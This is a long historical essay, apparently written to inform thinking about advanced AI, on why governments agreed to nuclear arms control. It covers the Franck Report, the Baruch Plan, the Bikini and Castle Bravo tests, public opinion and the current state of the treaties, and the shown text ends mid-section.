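# What Persuaded Governments to Cooperate on Nuclear Weapons, and Whether It Could Work for Advanced AI

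## What did governments agree to, and what might have persuaded them?

Nuclear arms control is agreement between rival governments to limit the building, testing, spread or use of nuclear weapons, short of abolishing them. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the first plan for international control failed soon afterwards, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two rivals did not agree to stop testing in the open air until 1963, and did not accept any limit on their long-range missiles until 1972. Several more limits followed, the last of which expired in February 2026.

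People disagree about why governments made these agreements. One familiar account is that people saw what the bomb does, campaigners spread that knowledge, and frightened publics pushed their leaders into treaties. Another is that leaders signed when a limit suited them, and the public's horror mattered little. To judge between the two, we need a little physics, a list of the agreements' terms, and some idea of what would count as evidence.

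### The weapons

A bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima works by fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom and splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. In a dense enough lump of the right material, this chain reaction finishes in about a millionth of a second. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses a fission explosion to squeeze and heat a second charge until forms of hydrogen in it fuse, which releases far more energy. Fission bombs become impractical beyond a certain size, but designers can make hydrogen bombs larger by adding more fuel, with no obvious limit.

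A bomb's yield is the energy its explosion releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, had a yield of about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much. The largest Soviet test, in 1961, reached about 50 megatons.

Fallout is radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion lifts into the air and that later settles on land, water and food. When the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil, and the radioactive remains of the split atoms stick to it. The heavier grains fall within hours, mostly downwind. A very large bomb also throws fine particles into the stratosphere, where they drift for months or years before landing, often in countries that have no part in the dispute. The Castle Bravo test caused the worst radiological disaster in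 American history, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). A test deep underground leaves nearly all of its debris in the rock.

### The agreements and where they stand

The table lists the main attempts by the year in which governments proposed, signed or adopted them. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. "Strategic" here describes long-range weapons that can reach the rival's homeland.

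| Year | Attempt | What it limited | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan, a US proposal at the United Nations | Would have put all dangerous atomic work, from mines to reactors, under an international authority, after which the US would give up its bombs | Failed; the Soviet Union refused it |
| 1958 | Test moratorium (US, Soviet Union, Britain) | All test explosions, through parallel promises without a treaty | Over since 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing |
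| 1963 | Hotline | No weapons; set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow for crises | No end date; the two sides later modernised the link |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground | In force; more than 120 parties |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread: only the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate disarmament | In force; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
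| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Froze the number of US and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles, with no limit on warheads | Expired in 1977 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites for each side, later one | Over since 2002, when the US withdrew |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Abolished US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Over since 2019, when the US withdrew |
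| 1991 | START I | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers for each side, under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in December 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions, underground ones included | Not in force; nine of the 44 ratifications it needs are missing |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side | Expired on 5 February 2026; no successor |
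| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the "ban treaty") | Development, testing, possession, use and threat of use | In force since January 2021 for its 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed |

Every agreement in the table that limited the size or type of American and Soviet (later Russian) forces has ended. The surviving agreements restrict nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons, maintain a line for emergency communication, or bind countries without nuclear weapons.

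New START had weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that would include China, whose stock of warheads had grown from about 200 in 2020 to more than 600. China declined. The newspaper's count of more than half a century of caps ending with New START is a little generous, because SALT I lapsed in 1977, START I took effect only in 1994, and for much of the time between them any limits the two governments kept to were voluntary.

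The position on testing is better, though not secure. CTBTO, which prepares the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for entry into force, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The ratifications exclude the nine states that matter most. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Governments have still mostly acted as if the treaty bound them. They have carried out more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades.

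Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said on 9 October 2026 that he knew of no state openly violating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's ban on explosive testing (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The United States accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests, including one at China's Lop Nur site in June 2020, and both deny it. Seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection because the treaty is not in force. The United States last tested in 1992, but Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis".

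The most recent summit changed none of these limits. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The statement also set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

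### Four explanations

The first possible explanation is public pressure. Citizens learn of a danger and use votes, marches, letters and the press to make it politically damaging for a leader to do nothing. They may learn from a demonstration, which is an event or image that shows people what a technology can destroy, whether or not anyone meant it to persuade. They may also learn from an awareness campaign, which is an organised effort by scientists, citizens or film-makers to turn knowledge of the danger into political demands. If this explanation is right, agreements should follow peaks of public concern and address what the public feared.

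A leader who has spent a week expecting war, or has read an honest briefing on what war would do, may also be frightened enough to want limits that no voter has asked for. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission under John F. Kennedy, recalled that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known." The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him to explain the 1963 treaty.

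Expert networks influence governments less visibly. Scientists and officials in several countries come to share a diagnosis of a problem, and each brings it to their own government. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Its members can rarely force a decision, but they supply the idea that a certain limit is possible and the technical means for each party to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. If such a group shaped a treaty, we would expect the treaty's terms to appear in expert papers years before they appear in a negotiator's instructions.

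The remaining explanation is strategic interest, which requires no change of heart. Two rivals may both be better off if both stop than if both continue, and the economist Thomas Schelling built the theory of arms control on that observation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the history in these terms. According to the paper, while the United States was far ahead, its policy was to lock in its lead. By the early 1960s it had lost much of that lead and neither side could expect to win a nuclear war, yet both kept seeking an advantage through bigger bombs, several warheads on one missile, and defences. The result was unstable, and arms control removed or limited the weapons and defences that made it so. This is a short summary in a paper on another subject and isn't based on archival research, but it explains the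 logic clearly.

These explanations overlap, and fear and self-interest are usually the hardest to tell apart. Mutual vulnerability, in which each rival can be destroyed whatever it does first, is frightening, and it is also why a limit on weapons can benefit both sides. One way to distinguish the two motives is to look at what changed shortly before a government acted. If its leaders had come to believe that the danger was greater than they had thought, demonstrations, campaigns and crises may have helped persuade them. If they had understood the danger for years, and the change was in the balance of forces, the cost of the arms race or the ability to check on the other side, greater awareness of the danger would probably have made little difference.

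Popular accounts seldom choose among the possible causes of a treaty. The museum's short history of the Partial Test Ban Treaty cites a textbook that calls it "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern" about damage from testing. The history also cites fear after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the desire to keep other countries from getting the bomb. All three may have contributed, but a list like this cannot show which were necessary.

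### Four ways to tell them apart

Dates are the easiest evidence to collect. A cause has to come before its effect, and a public outcry that died down ten years before a treaty is a weak explanation for it. But dates are misleading if one treats an agreement as a single event. Governments negotiated over nuclear testing for most of the decade before the 1963 test ban treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis came only ten months before the signing. The crisis may have sped up the final agreement, but it cannot explain why the talks began. It helps to ask separately why governments took up a subject, why each side changed its position, and why they finally agreed.

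Another kind of evidence is what leaders said when they did not expect the public to hear, in minutes, tapes, diaries and letters to one another. Public speeches are poor evidence of motive, since a leader will defend a treaty with whatever reason is most popular. Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen meeting that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but the statement he then joined did not limit any. Private records have faults too. Officials posture in front of colleagues, a politician who worries constantly about voters may never say so in a meeting, and Western archives are much more open than Soviet ones. Seaborg's remark about Kennedy is a later recollection by a man who had worked for the treaty, and a memorandum from the same month would be stronger evidence.

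The text of an agreement is harder to fake because negotiators fight over every clause. What they limit and what they deliberately leave out partly shows what they wanted. The hotline restrains no weapon, which fits a fear of misunderstanding in a crisis much better than opposition to the bomb itself. SALT I froze launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is more ambiguous. Its signatories sought "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", and a ban on all but underground tests does roughly that. Yet the historian Richard Rhodes, whom the museum quotes, points out that the same terms did little to limit the superpowers' own arms race and slowed other countries by making tests much more expensive. Negotiators also sometimes leave something out because nobody knows how to check it, and the three governments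 could not agree on how to verify compliance.

The last test is to look for cases where the supposed cause was present but no agreement followed. Accounts of successful treaties tend to omit these cases, so they have to be sought out. The ban treaty is one example. Its campaigners won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, and almost 150 countries attended its first review conference at the end of 2026 as parties, signatories or observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign, still credited the conference with some influence, citing a new British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law. If the conference did bring these about, they are real gains for the victims, but they don't take any weapons out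 of service. The pressure also came largely from governments and citizens outside the nuclear-armed states, so the case is weaker evidence about what voters in Washington or Moscow could achieve.

Expert advice has also failed at times. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other specialists proposed that nuclear-armed states open their old test sites to show that no forbidden activity was taking place, and some governments dismissed the idea as premature. Twenty-one years later Kimball was still asking for something similar. Strategic interest doesn't easily explain every outcome either. The United States and Russia could destroy each other in February 2026 as surely as in 1972, yet they let their last nuclear ceiling lapse. A defender of that explanation can plausibly reply that China's rise had changed the calculation, but anything a government signs or refuses to sign can be explained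 afterward as being in its interest. The explanation is useful only if it specifies the interest beforehand, based on force numbers, costs and who would gain from a freeze.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to create the conditions for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. Five nuclear powers affirmed the same words in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Trump, Xi and Putin repeated them in Shenzhen in November 2026. American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva to discuss missiles when the 1985 declaration was made, but the 2026 pledge had no such talks to build on.

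## Why did Hiroshima and the first public tests not bring agreement?

In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, seven Chicago scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, asked the US government to show the weapon to other nations before using it on anyone. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Glenn Seaborg, later chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy. The Franck Report, as their memorandum is known, proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

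Franck's group expected other countries to build the bomb within a few years, however much Washington kept secret, and thought only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. The group believed a surprise attack on a city would make that agreement harder to reach, because other governments would have little reason to trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and used it without warning. It therefore wanted the explosion to show American restraint as well as the bomb's power.

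On 16 June, the government's scientific panel (J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) advised against a demonstration. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also leaned towards the view of colleagues that using the bomb would save American lives and make later wars less likely. Compton later recalled more practical worries. The bomb might fail in front of observers, the Japanese might attack the aircraft if they knew where it was going, and officers determined to fight on might be unmoved by an explosion over empty ground.

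These objections were reasonable for a demonstration aimed at Japan, but Franck's group was thinking at least as much about the Soviet Union. To address that concern, the panel recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and asking how they might cooperate. But at the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

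### The scientists' campaign

A few scientists had already tried to persuade leaders in private. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these early proposals, reports that Churchill thought Bohr close to criminal and that Roosevelt afterwards wondered whether he was a security risk.

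After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, while others gave interviews, radio talks and speeches. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of the bomb's effects. They also tried to correct the widespread belief that there was an "atomic secret" the country could keep. They explained that the basic science was already public and that a rival needed industry, skill and money to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. It took four, which was much closer to the scientists' estimates.

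Zaidi and Dafoe argue that domestic pressure made Truman commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Secretary of State James Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. But the public wanted something different from what the scientists were proposing. In September about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October 67 percent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent supported control through the UN Security Council.

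The scientists also campaigned for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy within the United States, and succeeded when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, thought that this domestic campaign took far more of the scientists' energy that year than the American plans for international control did. The scientists were also unprepared when news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946 and support for cooperation fell.

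### What the plan required, and what Baruch changed

In January 1946 Byrnes asked his under-secretary, Dean Acheson, to prepare a policy. Acheson's committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer drafted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which appeared in March.

The consultants saw that an inspector visiting a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. They therefore proposed that no government run such plants. Anyone who enriched uranium outside the international system would then be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave.

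Governments would first create an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would take ownership of uranium and thorium mines, refineries, and every plant capable of producing bomb material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would do its own research, even on weapons, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and would still have plants on their own territory. The United States would hand over its materials, factories and bombs in phases, but could keep making bombs until the Authority existed.

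Countries could still have run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element differ in atomic weight, but chemical methods cannot separate them. The consultants admitted that a capable state might undo the mixing. Other scientists soon criticised them for relying on denaturing at all, and later experience supported the critics. The consultants also left open whether the Authority would destroy the existing bombs or keep them.

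Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the policy at the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had come to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet reply five days later.

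| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns and runs it, mines included | The Authority owns or manages the dangerous plants; private firms do more of the mining and refining | Governments keep it and promise to make no bombs |
| First step | Create the Authority | Survey each country's resources, including Soviet uranium | Bring a ban into force |
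| American bombs | Handed over in phases | Given up in a later stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Openness and early warning; no automatic punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country's own courts; the Security Council veto stays |

A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as relying on transparency and cooperation between the two powers. Baruch emphasised punishment instead, and spent much of the summer arguing about the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council had voted. If they were unwilling to fight, the two men argued, abolishing the veto would not help them.

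The order of the steps mattered more, because each government was asking the other to take the first serious risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans didn't know how far its science had progressed or what uranium it had. Baruch was asking to see both cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. If the United States then walked away, it would have the information and still have the bombs. Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have disarmed while trusting Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating.

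A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and had already committed to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. His recollection is late, and the Soviet side is much less well documented than the American one, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally agree with him. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

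In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), the commission kept working for another year and a half, and the negotiators reported a stalemate in May 1948.

### Bikini, before the world's press

On the day Baruch spoke, the Senate approved the first atomic tests since the war, according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*. The museum quotes a radio commentator of the time as saying that the Navy at Bikini was "preparing itself for the failure of the UN Atomic Energy Commission".

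The United States held Operation Crossroads in July 1946 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, after the Navy had moved 167 islanders off the atoll. The purpose was military. Air power enthusiasts wanted to show that one bomb could destroy a fleet, and the Navy wanted to show that ships would still be useful, so a joint task force anchored more than ninety of them in the lagoon. The government also wanted an audience, so it invited journalists and two observers from each of the other eleven countries on the UN commission, including the Soviet Union. Documents from the National Security Archive (2016) show that Harvard's president, James Conant, argued that the Russians would be more likely to agree to effective control if the United States stayed strong and kept producing bombs. Oppenheimer told Truman that the tests addressed a trivial question, because the bomb was overwhelmingly a weapon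 against cities.

The first test, Able, set off a bomb in the air on 1 July. It missed its aiming point by roughly half a kilometre or more and sank five ships. Most reporters watched from about twenty miles away, where they could barely feel the heat or hear the blast, and many filed disappointed stories before anyone had inspected the damage. *Operation Crossroads* (Mitchel, 1946) describes how the phrase "not so much", which reporters attributed to a Russian observer, set the tone. Two radio correspondents made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the bomb had gone off more than a mile too high. Mitchel worked on the task force's press staff and had an interest in blaming journalists, but an Army officer's private report on the damage supports him. The officer saw through field glasses that the fleet had suffered "a staggering blow".

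The Federation of American Scientists, one of the new campaigning groups, had warned of this misunderstanding. A bomb that flattens about a square mile will hit only a few ships in a scattered fleet, so the number of ships sunk was a poor guide to the damage it would do to a city.

The second test, Baker, on 25 July, was far more dangerous. The bomb exploded under water and threw about a million tons of lagoon water into the air, which fell back on the ships as radioactive spray. Within days the military's evaluation board secretly told Washington that the ships had become "radioactive stoves" that would have killed everyone on board. Sailors tried to scrub them clean until the radiation safety adviser, Stafford Warren, persuaded the admiral in charge to stop. Warren persuaded him partly by showing him an X-ray-like picture of a fish, made by the radiation from its own body.

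Few people heard about the contamination at the time. About half as many correspondents covered Baker as had covered Able, and they reported mostly the explosion and the sinkings. Although this was the most photographed weapons test in history, the contamination, its most frightening result, was hard to capture on camera. According to the historian Robert Jacobs, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from Hiroshima*, the military hid the contamination until David Bradley, a doctor on the monitoring team, published a book about it in 1948.

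### What Americans made of it

The Social Science Research Council, an American academic body, surveyed people across the United States in June 1946, before the Bikini tests, and in August, after them, using both polls and long interviews. Cornell University published the results as *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*, and Sylvia Eberhart (1947) summarised the interviews for the *Bulletin*.

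By August, 98 percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, though a third could not say, even vaguely, what the United Nations was for. Many had expected the Bikini bombs to destroy more ships, but they still regarded the bomb as unlike any other weapon. This is better evidence of public opinion than Mitchel's impression that people now thought of the bomb as an exploding cigar.

People surveyed in the summer of the Bikini tests were much less frightened than the scientists had hoped. Half said they were not worried at all, many others were worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Most people were calm even after a year of headlines and lectures, and two bomb tests covered on radio and in newsreels. The figures come from a single summer, so they cannot show whether the tests raised or lowered fear.

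Only one in seven of the people who were not worried about the bomb argued that it posed no threat to them, so ignorance of the danger explains little of their lack of worry. The rest mostly said that worrying was useless, that they were busy, or that the problem belonged to somebody else. One told an interviewer that the bomb could destroy whole cities, but added, "I let the government worry about it." Another, who was picking apples at a dollar a bushel, saw no need to think about the bomb.

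People could also accept the scientists' facts without drawing their conclusion. Most of those who guessed thought other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, yet they overwhelmingly opposed putting it under UN control, which they generally took to mean giving the secret away. Well over a third believed the United States would develop a defence before any other country had a bomb, reasoning that the scientists who had invented the bomb could surely invent a way to stop it. Some found the bomb's power reassuring because they thought no government would dare start a war. Eberhart doubted that repeating the warnings would change much, but she expected people to react strongly to any incident that brought the danger close.

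### What Moscow made of it

The two Soviet observers at Bikini were the physicist Mikhail Mescheryakov and Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. Alexandrov told an American biologist that the test was intended "to frighten the Soviets", but that they were "not afraid" and had wonderful planes that could bomb American cities. The biologist suspected a bluff, and his account reached Washington through an intelligence report. But the two men's reports home were similar in tone. A memorandum based on them for the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, recorded "general disappointment" with the first explosion.

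American officials also asked the observers about the Baruch Plan. The observers replied that it left the United States too powerful. When the Americans pointed out that they had promised to destroy their bombs, the observers answered, "But we don't believe you."

Bikini had the remote island and foreign observers that Franck's group had asked for, but it is a poor test of their idea because they had wanted the demonstration to come before any attack, as evidence of good faith. By July 1946 the United States had destroyed two cities and was openly studying how to use the bomb in war. The observers' distrust is roughly what Franck's group had predicted, although Stalin might have been just as distrustful if the United States had first demonstrated the bomb in a desert.

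The American military learned the most from the Bikini tests, but its findings did not favour disarmament. In 1947 the evaluation board concluded that atomic bombs, used in large numbers with other weapons such as germs, could depopulate large parts of the earth. Because of this danger, it recommended that the United States keep its lead and that Congress define when a president could strike first at a country preparing an atomic attack. Officials kept the report secret until 1975.

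### A brief opening, or a reason to build?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a spectacular new technology, arriving during a political crisis, can make radical proposals respectable for a while. The dates support them. In 1944, Bohr failed to win support for international control of the bomb. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, formally offered to give it up to an international body. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted a comparable plan. Experts had been discussing international control since 1944, and Hiroshima helped them get a hearing. So did the world war, which had convinced many people that ordinary diplomacy had failed, and a single case cannot separate the two effects.

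Support for cooperation was shallow, however. Byrnes came to favor it after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets, and he set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in his own department. Other officials calculated that negotiating would please voters and that Moscow would be blamed if the talks failed. The chance for agreement faded in the first half of 1946 because of spies, disputes over Iran and Turkey, and a growing belief that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. Americans still believed in the bomb's power that summer, so knowing more about its effects would probably not have preserved that chance.

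The other reading is that Stalin learned from Hiroshima mainly that he needed a bomb of his own. He already had a small programme and good spies, but the attack raised the programme's priority. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put the work under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief. As far as historians can tell, he was not especially afraid of the weapon or of an arms race, and he expected to catch up.

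Both readings are partly right, but about different governments. The shock helps explain why Washington made an offer. Stalin's decision to build a bomb explains much better why no agreement followed, and it fits the account based on strategic interest. The United States expected to keep its monopoly and the Soviet Union intended to end it, so neither could gain much from a freeze. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances, such as equal forces or Stalin's early death, could have changed the result.

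The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the Nagasaki design, on 29 August 1949. Beria reportedly telephoned Mescheryakov, who had seen the explosions at Bikini, to ask whether the Soviet explosion had looked like the American ones. The United Nations suspended its talks on atomic control that November, and the United States went on to build the hydrogen bomb.

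## How did fallout become a public issue?

On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, called Mike, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The 10.4-megaton explosion destroyed the island where the device stood. The government kept nearly all the details secret, and no mass protest followed. In March 1954 another test in the Marshall Islands dropped radioactive ash on people who had no part in it, including the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By April newspapers in many countries were writing about fallout.

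### Castle Bravo and the islanders

The Castle Bravo bomb went off on an islet at Bikini Atoll early on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The usual explanation is that they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert, when it also fed the fusion reaction. The National Security Archive's document collection *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact nature of their error was still classified.

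Bravo produced so much fallout partly because of its size and partly because the bomb sat on a reef. The fireball drew up about ten million tons of coral, and much of it came down nearby as fallout. The Soviet test of 1961 was three times as powerful but produced far less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground. American officials blamed a shift in the wind for carrying Bravo's fallout to inhabited islands. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a study for a Pentagon agency, rejects that explanation. It argues that the Mike test had misled the planners by leaving so little fallout that they saw no need to move anyone beforehand.

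On Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, people saw the flash and felt the heat, and hours later a powder fell from the sky. Nobody had told them what to do about fallout, but Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns during a drought. The task force running the test did not realize how bad the contamination was until the following afternoon, and a destroyer arrived only on the morning of 3 March. It picked up the people on Rongelap and 18 others who were fishing at a neighbouring atoll. In the following weeks some lost their hair, and burns appeared where fallout had lain on bare skin, the worst on the tops of their feet. Another ship took 154 people off Utirik, farther east.

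The task force left about 400 people on Ailuk, the next inhabited atoll to the south. It expected them to receive a lifetime dose of a little under 20 roentgens, the unit of exposure then in use, and judged that this would not make them ill. The limit for its own personnel was 3.9 roentgens. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, two available ships could have taken everyone.

A week after the test, the military set up Project 4.1, a study of how the islanders' bodies responded to radiation. Some Marshallese later said the government had planned the exposure as an experiment. Kunkle and Ristvet found no medical study of people in the planning papers written before the test, though they understand why decades of examinations left islanders feeling like guinea pigs. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 to an atoll that was still contaminated, and in 1985 more than 300 of them left again on a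 Greenpeace ship.

The islanders also protested. On 20 April 1954 their representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to make the Americans take precautions and pay for the damage. The United States replied that these suggestions were reasonable, but defended the tests as good for peace and security and said it saw no medical reason to expect lasting harm. The petition had little effect on its own, as the islands were remote and the United States governed them.

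### How the secret came out

The US government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the bombs, admitted that some islanders and Americans had been exposed to radiation but said that nobody had burns and everyone was well. It did not yet know about the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a tuna boat with a crew of 23 that had been fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion.

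Ash fell on the boat for nearly three hours. The men soon felt sick and their skin hurt, but they did not connect this with the bomb and sent no radio report. They docked at Yaizu on 14 March. According to Mandala Projects, a collection of case studies, a student alerted a reporter for the *Yomiuri* newspaper, which published the story on 16 March. By 19 March newspapers as far away as New Zealand were printing a leaked claim that the explosion had been three or four times stronger than expected (The Press, 1954). The claim overstated the error a little, but readers learned from it that the scientists had lost control of the size of their own test.

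Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that the boat "must have been well within the danger area", a remark that the Embassy of Japan (1954) quoted back to Washington. The boat was outside the area, by 14 miles according to a State Department telegram and about 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. Being outside it did not mean a boat was safe, since the Navy had drawn the area to keep foreign observers away. Strauss also told the president's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship". The American embassy asked the Japanese government about the fishermen's politics, and the Foreign Ministry found no Communist connections.

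Doctors in Japan needed to know which radioactive substances the men had taken in. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist who had hurried to Yaizu, wrote to the Commission to ask, but it would not tell him, according to The Friday Times' *The Lucky Dragon*. American specialists kept the composition of the ash secret because it offered clues to the bomb's design, so about a dozen chemists in Tokyo worked it out themselves. Okuaki (2019), in *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments*, reports that they identified 27 radioactive substances within a month. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, later used Nishiwaki's data to show that Bravo had got most of its energy from splitting uranium, which is why it produced so much fallout.

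Officials also tried to calm fears about fish. On 31 March Strauss denied that the tests had contaminated any catch except the one on the *Lucky Dragon*. Ten days earlier the US embassy had warned Japan not to export contaminated fish to the United States, and a Commission official then arranged for frozen tuna to be checked at Yokohama. In July a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi, whom Okuaki cites, thinks the Commission declared the ocean safe for political reasons. In his view it had too little data to know, so it was not hiding a clear finding. Japan's Fisheries Agency sent scientists on a 51-day voyage, which gave the first real measure of how far the contamination had spread.

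Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died on 23 September. American doctors thought his treatment had killed him, because he had received at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma and died after an infection. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) states that radiation certainly played a role. Even if the American doctors were right, he was in hospital because of the fallout, and the Japanese public regarded him as a victim of the hydrogen bomb. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955.

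### A film of a distant explosion

Strauss had meant his press conference on 31 March to reassure people. Time printed an exchange in which reporters asked what a hydrogen bomb could do and he replied that it could be made large enough "to take out a city". When one asked how big a city, he said "Any city" and agreed that this included New York.

The next day American television showed *Operation Ivy*, the official film of the Mike test, which the military had made for the president and senior officers. In October 1953 Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration, had asked for a "sanitized" version to show a conference of mayors, to get them to prepare their cities for attack.

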